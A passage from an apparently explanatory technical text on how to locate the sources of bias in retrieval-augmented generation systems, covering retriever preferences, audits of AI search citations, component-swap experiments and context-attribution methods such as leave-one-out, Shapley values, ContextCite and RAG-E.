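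Most of the ten favoured early text, but one, NV-Embed-v2, favoured late text. Training data may explain these differences. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on examples with the answer always at the beginning, always in the middle or always at the end, and each model came to favour the position it had been trained on. An investigator therefore has to test the embedder in use.

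The same applies to text written by language models. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine-written versions of the same content. They measured each retriever's preference by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five results from the human share, giving more weight to higher ranks. The five retrievers trained mainly on labelled examples of relevant passages favoured machine-written text on every dataset, though not always by a significant margin. General-purpose embedders had mixed preferences.

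Huang, Bi and colleagues also trained three retrievers from the mixed groups on labelled examples, and all three shifted towards machine-written text. Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012 on one dataset. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but lengthening them didn't reverse the preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching retrievers are less consistent. If one side of a debate publishes more machine-written articles, the choice of retriever could affect the balance of the results.

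### Where the list stops

The cut-off matters when the full ranking is balanced but the top few documents are not. Recomputing the mean at several depths, as in the table of invented figures, shows whether this is happening.

A low cut-off also produces uneven lists by chance. If a system drew four papers at random from the eight in the example, it would get two from each side only 51 percent of the time and three or more from one side the rest of the time. One uneven list is therefore poor evidence of a biased retriever, and an investigator needs to test many questions to see whether the lists keep favoring the same side.

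### What outside audits can show

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a commercial product. They can see the sources an answer cites, but usually not the system's search queries, the candidate pool or the uncited pages given to the model.

Search models can leave many of the pages they visit uncited. Strauss and colleagues analysed about 14,000 answers from these models in March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and left a median of five uncited. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92 percent of answers. OpenAI's logs and citations listed almost the same pages, but 7 percent of the cited pages were missing from the logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed its logs, so even a company's logs may omit pages the model read.

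Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the traditional engines returned 10.3 on their first page of results. Of the domains in the data, 37 percent appeared only in AI search and 38 percent in both AI and traditional search.

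They also rated the sources' politics using Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores news outlets from left to right. The sources leaned left on average for every product, including Google and Bing. The study had no candidate pool for comparison, so that lean might reflect the queries or the news available online. The ratings also apply to whole outlets rather than to the cited articles, and they cover few of the sources. In *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), the same database covered only 18.7 percent of the references in Google's AI Overviews and 20.8 percent of traditional results.

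In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) instead compared search results with external benchmarks. They had bots enter neutral queries in the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, then counted mentions of parties and politicians in the headlines and web addresses of the results. In the European election, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points above its share in polls, 32 above its previous election result and 17 above its share of media coverage.

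The finding holds against three different reference points, but it concerns only mentions, and an article attacking a party counts as a mention of it. Damião and colleagues also tested Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which in their test could not, so the ChatGPT results are evidence about the model's memory and not about document selection. The researchers say the mechanisms are unclear and suggest user engagement, search demand, search engine optimisation and deliberate changes by the companies as possible causes.

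An outside audit can show that a product's citations lean one way relative to a stated reference point, that two products cite different sources, or that rewording a question changes the citations. It can't show whether the index, the retriever or the cut-off caused these patterns, or even whether they arose in retrieval. In the Icelandic study, for example, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in any of its 287 web-search answers. The search may have failed to return RÚV's pages, or the model may have received them but not cited them.

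## Swap the retriever or the model and compare the answers

Investigators who can run a system's parts separately can learn more than an outside audit shows. They can replace the retriever or the generator, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. If the skew shrinks with a different retriever, the original retriever's choice of documents contributed to it. If the skew shrinks when a different generator reads the same documents, the way the original generator weighted or combined them contributed.

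### What to hold fixed

Suppose a system answers questions about the minimum wage, and its answers average +0.6 on the claim that raising it reduces employment. The investigator replaces the embedder with BM25, and the average falls to +0.2. They then put the embedder back and replace the generator, and the average is +0.5. In these invented figures, changing the retriever had four times the effect of changing the generator. But that result applies only to these two replacements, and another generator might have brought the average down to 0.

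In many systems, the model that writes the answer also rewrites the query, so swapping the model would also change which documents are retrieved. The investigator can prevent this by saving the documents from the first run and giving both models the same list in the same order. The instructions around the documents also have to stay the same.

Retriever swaps are harder to control because two retrievers rarely differ only in their lean. If BM25 returned papers that had little to do with employment, the generator might have relied on its parametric memory instead. The lower average would then come from less relevant documents rather than more balanced ones. Scoring both lists for relevance as well as lean helps distinguish these explanations.

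Small differences may also be due to chance. If a generator picks one of two sides on each of 200 questions, its average score has a standard error of up to 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 between two systems is weak evidence that they differ.

### Forty embedders and six generators

Kim and colleagues tested 240 combinations of embedder and generator. They trained a small embedder, GTE-base, to place questions closer to documents about women or with conservative views, and further from documents about men or with liberal views. By varying how much of the embedder they trained, how fast and for how long, they produced 60 embedders with different gender biases and 60 with different political biases. From each group they picked 20 that were spread evenly across the range of bias, and connected each one to six generators: Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), Gemma 2 in two sizes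 (9 and 27 billion), and Mistral 7B.

The gender test had 145 questions that the generator answered with a name, such as that of a famous athlete. The political test had 200 questions, and for each one the generator chose between a liberal and a conservative statement. The generator read only the document that the embedder ranked first. All scores run from −1 (men, or liberal views) to +1 (women, or conservative views).

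For every generator, the lean of the answers rose in a roughly straight line as the lean of the embedder rose. Kim and colleagues describe this with the formula

*R* = *s* · *E* + *L* + ε

Here *R* is the average lean of the system's answers, *E* is the average lean of the top-ranked documents, and *L* is the average lean of the generator's closed-book answers. ε covers other effects, such as irrelevant or poor documents. The coefficient *s* is the **sensitivity**, which is how much of a change in the documents' lean reaches the answers. If *s* is 0.5 and the documents shift by 0.2, the answers shift by 0.1. The documents' lean makes no difference when *s* is 0, and the answers shift as much as the documents do when *s* is 1.

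All six generators were highly sensitive to the documents on gender. On politics they were less sensitive and differed more, with Llama 405B among the most sensitive and the Gemma models the least. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following instructions, including the instruction to use the document. A generator with a strong lean of its own could still respond to the documents. Mistral's answers without documents scored −0.81 on politics, yet it was more sensitive than either Gemma model.

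The formula also gives the embedder that would cancel the skew. Setting *R* to 0 gives

*E*<sub>0</sub> = −(*L* + ε) / *s*

If the generator still leans liberal when the documents average 0, *L* + ε is negative and *E*<sub>0</sub> is positive, so the embedder has to lean conservative to cancel this. A neutral embedder would leave that lean in place. On gender, the cancelling embedder leaned towards women for all six generators, by 0.32 to 0.38. On politics, it leaned conservative for five of the six.

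A less sensitive generator needs an embedder with a stronger opposing bias. If the required *E*<sub>0</sub> is above +1, no embedder can balance the system. In an extra test, Kim and colleagues could not balance Qwen 2 7B on politics, because it leaned strongly and had very low sensitivity.

### How little the closed-book lean predicts

An investigator can't predict the skew of the whole system by measuring the embedder and the generator separately, although the formula suggests otherwise. In the published political scores for Llama 405B, for example, the model's closed-book lean was −0.81, the original embedder's lean was −0.43, and the two together scored −0.47. The cancelling embedder scored +0.04.

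If the original embedder and the cancelling embedder both sit on the fitted line, the line rises by 0.47 as the embedder's lean rises by 0.47, so *s* is about 1. The line's intercept, which is the system's lean when the documents average 0, is then about −0.04. If ε were 0, the intercept would equal the closed-book lean of −0.81, and the formula would predict −0.43 − 0.81 = −1.24 for the original system, which is below the lowest possible score. So ε has to be about +0.77, which cancels nearly all of the closed-book lean.

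The same calculation is possible for the other generators. The last two columns are estimates from two points on each line, not values that Kim and colleagues report.

| Generator | Closed-book lean | System with original embedder | Embedder that gives zero skew | Implied sensitivity | Implied intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
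| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | +0.43 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.54 | −0.29 |

The three Llama models have nearly the same closed-book lean, but their intercepts range from −0.24 to −0.04. Only the Gemma models have intercepts close to their closed-book scores. Gemma 27B is also the only generator whose bias would be cancelled by a liberal-leaning embedder. However, its line is almost flat, so changing the intercept by 0.02 would move the zero point by about 0.2.

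A different formula fits these political scores better. Suppose a generator follows the document on a share *s* of the questions and gives its closed-book answer on the rest. Then

*R* = *s* · *E* + (1 − *s*) · *L*

With the sensitivities in the table, this gives intercepts within 0.10 of the implied ones for all six generators. When a generator nearly always follows the document, its own bias can affect only a few answers.

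This is a rough check on six sets of figures, and it fails on gender. The implied sensitivities for gender run from 0.83 to 1.12, so very little of the closed-book lean should remain, but the implied intercepts are still between −0.30 and −0.40. This may be because a document scores 0 if it mentions no one, or both a man and a woman, which leaves the choice of name to the generator.

The instructions may also explain part of the difference, because in the political test they changed when the document was added. Kim and colleagues told the generator to choose the best answer when it had no document, and to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it had one. In the gender test, the instruction was the same in both conditions, and the intercepts keep more than half of the closed-book lean.

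The straight line is better supported than the formula's explanation of the intercept. It also appeared with a second embedder and other document collections, although the sensitivities shifted. An investigator who wants to know *s* should therefore measure it on their own system, with their own prompt, rather than copy a published value.

The document scores are reported more precisely than the labeling supports. A language model judged whether each document leaned left or right. In a check on political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time. Each test also allowed only two groups and one document. On political questions, the generator had to pick a side, whereas a normal answer about the minimum wage could report both.

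### Adding more documents

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the line to two, three and five documents. To change the lean without retraining the embedder, which can make its results less relevant, they kept GTE-base and split the document collection into two groups. For each position in the context, a program took the document from group 1 with probability *m* and from group 2 otherwise. The expected lean at that position is 2*m* − 1, so *m* = 0.8 gives +0.6.

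They ran four generators with many combinations of leans, including all 243 ways of setting five positions to −1, 0 or +1. Then they fitted

*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*E*<sub>*k*</sub> + *b*

where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the lean of the first document, *w*<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity to that position, and *b* is a single intercept that combines *L* and ε. To test the fit, they predicted the results of combinations that they had left out. On politics, the predictions accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the variation in the answers' lean. On gender, they did as well with two documents, but with five documents the figure for Gemma fell to 40 percent. Gemma often refused to answer these questions, and Zhao and colleagues think that may be part of the reason.

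The effect of each position shrank as the number of documents grew. But a new retriever can change the document in every position at once, and those effects add up, so a system that reads five documents isn't necessarily less sensitive to its retriever than a system that reads one.

The political results may overstate how closely generators follow documents in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues took the documents and answer options from the same collection of paired political statements, so a retrieved document could closely match one of the options.

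Refusals also distort the closed-book comparison because Zhao and colleagues count each one as 0. Without documents, Gemma refused 89 percent of the 200 political questions and scored −0.10, which looks nearly neutral. That score implies that 21 of its 22 answers were liberal and one was conservative, an average of −0.91. With one retrieved document, Gemma answered 169 questions, and those answers averaged about −0.20. Retrieval made the answers much more balanced, but the overall score moved to −0.165, which looks like a liberal shift, because Gemma answered far more questions.

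### Swapping the document collection

An investigator can also keep the retriever and the generator and swap the document collection, for example replacing one that repeats a stereotype with one that contradicts it. If the answers change to match the collection, the documents are causing the bias. If the answers repeat the stereotype with both collections, the generator probably contributes, though the investigator should first check that the retriever found the contradicting documents.

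Kim and colleagues tried a version of this with Llama 405B. They built small collections with equal numbers of documents on each side, 352 for gender and 2,564 for politics, and changed the proportions. As the lean of the collection increased, so did the lean of the answers, and the relationship was linear except with an embedder they had trained very heavily.

Giving documents to a model that had none can reduce or increase the skew in its answers. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding one document changed Llama 8B's political lean from −0.72 to −0.30 and its gender lean from −0.07 to −0.80. The political collection was evenly balanced, and the retriever's top documents leaned only −0.12. The gender collection had more biographies of men than of women, and the retriever's top documents leaned −0.80, the same as the answers.

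So whether retrieval raises or lowers bias depends on the collection as well as the model. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) compares models before and after retrieval on more than 13 types of bias, and reports that standard RAG generally reduces bias across several collections. Retrieval from a different collection may not have the same effect, as Llama's gender result shows.

### Longer answers

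*Measuring the Fairness Gap Between Retrieval and Generation in RAG Systems* (Avula, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 topics with eight templates to make 368 open-ended queries. The templates include one about the factors that have shaped a topic and one about its possible future. None of this requires a system to choose between A and B, which most users don't ask for. The systems retrieved 8, 16 or 32 passages with either BM25 or the BGE embedder, and several Llama and Mistral models wrote the responses.

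Avula and colleagues measured **exposure**, which is how much attention each group gets, for groups based on gender and place. The passage at rank *i* in the retrieved list has the weight 1 / log(1 + *i*), so earlier passages count for more. A group's exposure is the sum of its passages' weights.

For the response, they gave a passage weight for each sentence it supports. A sentence counts for more if it resembles the rest of the response, which they take as a sign that it is central. They rescaled these weights so the two totals match. In both cases, the score is the squared distance between actual and target exposure, so 0 is best. Half of the target comes from the relevant documents, and the other half comes from world population figures for places or an equal split for gender.

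The responses were less fair than the retrieved lists at all three context sizes (8, 16 and 32 passages), although the gap narrowed with more passages. The list's score strongly predicted the response's score. With 8 passages the coefficient was 0.969, so a list that scored 0.01 worse led to a response that scored about 0.0097 worse. The coefficient fell to 0.800 with 16 passages and 0.770 with 32. Avula and colleagues conclude that responses largely inherit the bias of the retrieved list, and that more passages let the generator depart from it more.

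Part of this link is arithmetic, because a response can only redistribute weight among the passages in its list. If all eight passages were about Europe, every weighting would give the same exposure. The score for responses also gets worse when a generator draws on only a few passages, even if it picks them without regard to group, because a small selection tends to be further from the target.

The coefficient isn't comparable to the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues measured, though the two look similar. Sensitivity describes how the direction of the answers follows the direction of the documents. A squared distance has no direction, so a list with too many men and a response with too many women could have the same score.

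The swaps in this study had more mixed results. With 8 passages and equally fair lists, responses based on BGE were fairer than those based on BM25, but the difference disappeared with 16 or 32 passages. For a list of 8 passages with a score of 0.02, Avula and colleagues estimate a response score of about 0.019 with BGE and 0.030 with BM25. At that length, the two retrievers' lists must differ in some way that affects the response but not the list's score.

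Changing the generator also affected fairness. Given the same passages, Llama 8B generally wrote fairer responses than the two smaller Llama models. But with 8 passages, the 3B model did worse than the 1B model, so size alone doesn't explain the ranking.

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, looked at a different outcome, which is whether a system is more accurate on questions about some groups than on others. Their systems read ten documents and wrote either a Wikipedia article from its title or a title from its article. They sorted the questions and documents into groups, such as popular and unpopular topics, and measured three things for each group:

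- **Exposure** is the group's share of the retrieved documents.
- **Utility** is how much a document from the group improves the answer when the generator reads it alone, compared with the closed-book answer.
- **Attribution** is how often the group's documents support the finished answer, according to a model that checks whether one text implies another.

Exposure describes document selection, and attribution is meant to capture what the generator used. Utility depends on both the retriever and the generator.

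Retrieval improved average accuracy, but in most cases it widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. For geography articles, adding BM25 retrieval to Gemma widened the gap between topics of different popularity from 8.3 to 20.8 points. Exceptions are more common than the overall result suggests. For example, retrieval narrowed the gap in 18 of 24 comparisons when the task was to write titles for geography articles.

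Dehghan and McDonald then checked whether groups with higher exposure, utility or attribution also had more accurate answers. The correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They suggest that groups with poor closed-book answers have the most room to improve, even when few of their documents are retrieved or used.

These are correlations, so they don't show that giving a group more exposure would change its accuracy. They are also fragile, because each category had only four groups. With four groups, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, arises by chance one time in twelve.

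### Retriever or generator?

In an earlier study, *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) concluded that the retriever had the most influence on both fairness and accuracy. They gave systems a topic and two items, one linked to a woman and one to a man, and asked which was relevant. When both were relevant, a fair system would pick each about equally often.

BM25 moved the choices towards women, E5-large moved them towards men, and the smaller E5-base was closer to neutral. Changing the generator from Llama 3 8B to the 70B version also moved the choices towards men, while accuracy stayed about the same.

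In one test, Wu and colleagues gave the generator the correct documents for both items and changed only their order. The gap between women's and men's shares of the correct answers was −0.133 with the man's document first and −0.009 with the woman's first. This difference is hard to attribute to one component. The retriever sets the order, so a different ranking would fix the problem, but a generator that ignored order would have given the same answers both times, because it received the same two documents. By the definitions used here, this is a fault in evidence weighting that the retriever's ranking exposes.

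The studies also differ in ways that affect which component appears to matter more:

| Study | Documents read | Type of answer | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 | A name, or one of two statements | Direction of the lean |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 to 5 | One of two options | Direction of the lean |
| Avula and colleagues | 8 to 32 | Open-ended text | Distance from a target |
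| Dehghan and McDonald | 10 | A title or an article | Differences in accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | 1, 2 or 5 | Choice between items | Gap between women and men |

The task can change the ranking even within one study. With the original embedder, the six systems Kim and colleagues tested scored between −0.52 and −0.02 on politics, so the choice of generator made a large difference. On gender, the same six scored between −0.66 and −0.51. An investigator who ran only the gender test might conclude that the generator hardly matters.

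The number of documents matters because a generator given only one has nothing to compare it with. Given 32 passages, it can build quite different answers from the same list, which fits the falling coefficients that Avula and colleagues found. The effect of model size is less consistent. Larger Llama models were more sensitive to political documents in one study and wrote fairer responses in another, but in Wu and colleagues' tests the larger model was more biased towards men.

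The range of alternatives matters at least as much. Kim and colleagues trained embedders to lean strongly in both directions, so swapping retrievers could change the answers a lot. Wu and colleagues compared three existing retrievers but only two generators, both from the same model in different sizes. Including a generator from another family might have made the choice of generator look more important.

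None of these studies can therefore rank the components for someone else's system. It is more useful for investigators to compare the retrievers and generators they could deploy, on questions like those their users ask. Because the two components can interact, it is worth testing each new retriever with each new generator. A swap only allows whole answers to be compared, so even if changing the generator changes the bias, the investigator still doesn't know which documents the original generator relied on too heavily.

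## Measure which retrieved documents moved the answer

Context attribution estimates how much each piece of the context caused the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that if a document led the model to write a statement, removing the document should make the statement less likely. An investigator can therefore measure a document's influence by removing it. To find out why it had that influence, they have to leave it in the context and change one of its features, such as its position or author.

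### Removing one document at a time

Suppose a generator read four papers and wrote "raising the minimum wage costs jobs". In the leave-one-out method, the investigator keeps this sentence fixed, removes one paper, and computes how probable the same sentence is without it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, define the influence of document *d* as

*a*(*d*) = (1 / |*y*|) [ log *p*(*y* | *q*, *C*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*, *C* \ {*d*}) ]

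where *y* is the answer, |*y*| is its length in tokens, *q* is the question and *C* is the context. If removing a paper lowers the log-probability of a 20-token answer from −10 to −16, the paper's influence is 0.3 per token.

Keeping the answer fixed makes the method fast, because the model only has to score existing text and the runs can happen in parallel. Ten documents need 11 runs, one with the full context and ten that each leave out one document. The investigator can also score a single sentence of a longer answer, given everything the model wrote before it.

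But a paper can change the probability of a sentence without changing its lean, for example by making the phrase "own-wage elasticity" more likely. To measure the effect on lean directly, the investigator has to let the model write a new answer without the paper and score it from −1 to +1, averaging over several runs. This takes more compute and adds the judge's errors. A compromise that needs less compute is to fix two opposite conclusions, such as "costs jobs" and "does not cost jobs", and measure how removing the paper changes their relative probability.

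An investigator of bias should keep negative influence values. Liu and colleagues set them to zero because they want to know which documents the answer drew on. But if Dube's paper made "costs jobs" less likely, though not by enough to change the answer, its influence is negative, and setting that to zero would make it look as if the paper had no effect.

Removing a document also changes the position of the documents after it, which could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing text. Liu and colleagues checked this by replacing documents with neutral text of the same length. Their estimate of how influence changes with context size stayed nearly the same.

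In their controlled tests, the rate at which documents passed the threshold for use had an elasticity of −0.68 with respect to the number of documents, so doubling that number lowers the rate by about 38 percent. A paper with less influence among 20 documents than among five may therefore just have more competition. This is a reason not to compare raw influence between systems that read different numbers of documents.

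### When two documents make the same claim

Leave-one-out fails when documents can substitute for each other. Suppose documents A and B make the same claim, and either one alone moves the answer by 0.6:

| Documents in the context | Score of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | +0.6 |
| B only | +0.6 |
| A and B | +0.6 |

Removing either A or B alone doesn't change the score, because the other document still supplies the claim. Leave-one-out therefore gives both an influence of 0, although removing both would lower the score by 0.6.

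The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the effect of adding a document over all orders in which the documents could arrive. A adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is ½ (0.6) + ½ (0) = 0.3. B's value is also 0.3. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) note in *MaxShapley* that leave-one-out gives too little credit to redundant sources and that its scores need not add up to the total effect.

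When an investigator applies Shapley values to the lean of the answer, they do sum to the difference between the full answer's score and the closed-book answer's score. Suppose the closed-book answer scores +0.2, three papers raise the score by 0.3 each and a fourth lowers it by 0.1. The final score is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 = +1.0. The sizes of these changes match the weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 in the earlier worked example. The last 0.2, which that example assigned to synthesis, could therefore have come from the model's memory.

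A document's Shapley value, like a whole component's share, doesn't predict the effect of removing the document, so an investigator who plans to drop one should run the system without it.

The calculation also treats two copies of one study the same as two independent studies. If A is a working paper and B is a news story about it, they are a single piece of evidence, so it makes sense to remove or restore them together. Removing every paper that reports job losses can likewise test how much that side of the debate moved the answer.

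Real documents are rarely perfect substitutes, so leave-one-out may do better in practice than in this example. Liu and colleagues built contexts with redundant documents and checked whether each method's top-ranked documents covered all the known answers. The top documents from leave-one-out covered 79 percent of the answers, about 14 percentage points more than a random ranking. When two documents state the same fact, removing one probably still makes the exact wording of the answer slightly less likely. That small difference can be enough to rank the documents, but it understates how much they mattered.

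Exact Shapley values require a run for every possible subset of documents. Four documents have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. With ten documents and a fixed answer, an investigator who can run the model may be able to test every subset, but for longer contexts they have to estimate the values.

### Estimating influence from fewer runs

ContextCite works with sentences as well as whole documents, and a context can easily have a hundred sentences. It estimates their influence in four steps:

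1. Remove a random subset of the sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer with the remaining sentences, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat this for a few dozen random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. Its weights are the influence scores.

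The linear model is a **surrogate**, a simple stand-in for how the generator responds to its context. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the context, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

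They tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. On three datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and the model's attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well with Llama 3 8B but badly with Phi-3-mini, so an investigator can't assume that they work for a new model. Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out did slightly better than ContextCite when they removed whole documents from redundant contexts, so neither method is best for every kind of context.

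A linear surrogate can give reasonable weights and still describe the generator wrongly. A surrogate fitted without a penalty to the four rows of the table for A and B gives each document a weight of 0.3, the same as its Shapley value. But it predicts +0.15 with neither document and +0.75 with both, when the true scores are 0 and +0.6. With three interchangeable documents, each gets a weight of 0.15, so the weights add up to 0.45 instead of 0.6.

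Adding an interaction term fixes this. The formula 0.6*A* + 0.6*B* − 0.6*AB*, where each letter is 1 if the document is present and 0 if not, reproduces the table exactly. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for such interactions by fitting decision trees to the results of random removals. On average, their surrogates were about 15 to 25 percent more faithful to the models' outputs than linear ones. However, on questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context, their sampling rule requires between 768 and 7,168 runs per answer, compared with a few dozen for ContextCite.

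Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of runs. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each removal based on earlier results instead of at random, and report up to 30 percent fewer model queries for similar or better quality. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that every leave-one-out value can be estimated to within an error ε using a number of model calls that grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the effects of complicated interactions shrink quickly enough, and measurements on a small Llama model were consistent with this. However, even perfect estimates of leave-one-out values would give A and B an influence of 0.

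Gradients take the least compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the model covers the whole context. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how a tiny change in those numbers would change the probability of the answer. But a tiny change to A does little while B also supplies the claim, so the gradient can miss A's influence, just as leave-one-out does. Liaw and colleagues also warn that such local measurements can underestimate the effect of deleting something entirely.

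### Support is not influence

An entailment check uses a second model to judge whether a document implies a statement from the answer. It doesn't involve removing documents, and it needs no access to the generator, so it also works on commercial products. Dehghan and McDonald's attribution measure works this way, and Avula and colleagues likewise weighted passages by the sentences they supported.

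The check shows only that a document agrees with the answer. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, a model can produce matching text entirely from memory.

The opposite error occurs when a generator misreads its source. Suppose it reads the CBO report's estimate that 17 million workers would get a raise and writes that 17 million people would leave poverty. An entailment check finds no source for that sentence because the report doesn't support it. But removing the report would make the sentence much less likely, which shows that the report caused it.

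MaxShapley combines an entailment check with Shapley values. Patel and colleagues use a model to split the answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the best support score it contains for each point, averaged over the points. If A and B both support a claim with a score of 0.6, each gets 0.3, as in the removal example. But each would also get 0.3 if the generator had ignored both and answered from memory, so an investigator can't use the method to tell which sources moved the answer. Patel and colleagues designed it to decide how search companies should pay publishers, and a company might reasonably pay for support.

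Their method does solve a practical problem. When they had a model grade whole answers, it gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would read as equivalent. An investigator who regenerates the answer after each removal could mistake this noise for a document's influence. Scoring support for one point at a time is more stable, and it used less than 6 percent of the tokens that exact Shapley values needed.

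Measures of text similarity are weaker still. Liu and colleagues built contexts with exactly two documents that contained answers, and tested whether each method ranked those two above the rest. A score of 1 means it always did, and 0.5 is chance. When the other documents were on unrelated subjects, BM25 and embedding similarity scored close to 1 with 24 documents, and leave-one-out scored 0.83. When the other documents were on the same subject but contained no answer, BM25 and embedding similarity fell to 0.44 and 0.48 with three documents, while leave-one-out scored 0.88. Documents about the minimum wage are all on the same subject, so similarity would be a poor guide to which of them a generator used. The test assumes that the model took its answers from the two documents and not from memory.

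The costs of these methods for one answer and ten documents compare as follows:

| Method | Runs needed | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 scoring runs | Token probabilities | Misses documents that duplicate each other |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 scoring runs | Token probabilities | Cost doubles with each added document |
| Linear surrogate | 32 or more scoring runs | Token probabilities | Can't represent interactions |
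| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | The model's weights | Measures only tiny changes |
| Entailment check | Ten checks per statement by another model | Text only | Shows agreement, not influence |

An investigator without token probabilities can still use the first three methods by generating and scoring new answers, at a higher cost.

### Comparing the retriever's ranking with the generator's use

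Influence scores also show whether a generator relies on the documents that the retriever ranked highest. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) presents RAG-E, a framework for measuring this.

For the retriever, RAG-E uses **integrated gradients**, which explain a document's score by its individual words. It starts from a blank version of the document, in which a placeholder for unknown words replaces every ordinary token. It then changes the blank version into the real one in *L* = 100 small steps. The contribution of token *i* is

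β<sub>*i*</sub> = (φ<sub>*i*</sub> − φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup>) · (1/*L*) Σ ∂*s*/∂φ<sub>*i*</sub>

where φ<sub>*i*</sub> represents the real token, φ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>0</sup> represents the placeholder, *s* is the retriever's score, and the sum runs over the steps. Averaging over the whole path makes this more reliable than a gradient at one point. The contributions add up approximately to the difference between the scores of the real and blank documents.

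RAG-E estimates a Shapley value for each document's effect on each token of the generator's answer. With ten documents, it samples 100 of the 1,024 subsets, in pairs that each contain every document once. It then computes the values from 200 random selections of those subsets and averages the results. This took about 28 seconds per question, including answer generation, compared with 32 seconds for ContextCite.

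In a test of how well each method's scores predict the effect of masking the documents, RAG-E's method got about 0.71 and ContextCite 0.38. The test favours RAG-E because it scored each token of the answer separately, while ContextCite gives one score for the whole answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of which method better explains a conclusion.

To compare the two components, Randl and colleagues introduce the Weighted Alignment between Retriever and Generator (WARG). They first convert the generator's positive influence scores to shares, and count a document as used if its share is more than 1.5 times an equal share. With ten documents, that means more than 15 percent. Then

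WARG = (*m*<sub>used</sub> − *m*<sub>unused</sub>) / *D*<sub>max</sub>

where *m*<sub>used</sub> and *m*<sub>unused</sub> are the mean retriever scores of the used and unused documents, and *D*<sub>max</sub> is the difference there would be if the generator had used the same number of documents from the top of the ranking. Suppose five documents have retriever scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator uses the first and the fourth. The means are 3.5 and 2.67, a difference of 0.83. Using the top two would have given 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, so WARG is 0.83 / 2.5 = 0.33. A score of 1 means that the generator used the retriever's top choices, and a negative score means that it favoured documents lower down.

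Randl and colleagues tested two embedders with three generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B), giving each generator the top ten documents. They counted two kinds of mismatch. In "wasted retrieval", the retriever's first choice is not among the three documents with the most influence on the answer. In "noise distraction", the most influential document is not among the retriever's top three. The ranges cover the six combinations of embedder and generator:

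| Dataset | Wasted retrieval | Noise distraction |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, films and so on) | 40.5–77.5% | 31.5–83.0% |
| TREC CAsT (questions from conversations) | 32–47% | 30–48% |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 16–41% | 15–44% |

If a generator's reliance on ten documents were unrelated to their rank, both figures would be 70 percent. Llama and Qwen were above chance on PopQA with both embedders, while Gemma was well below it. But Gemma had the most mismatches on the other two datasets, so the result depends on the questions as well as the generator.

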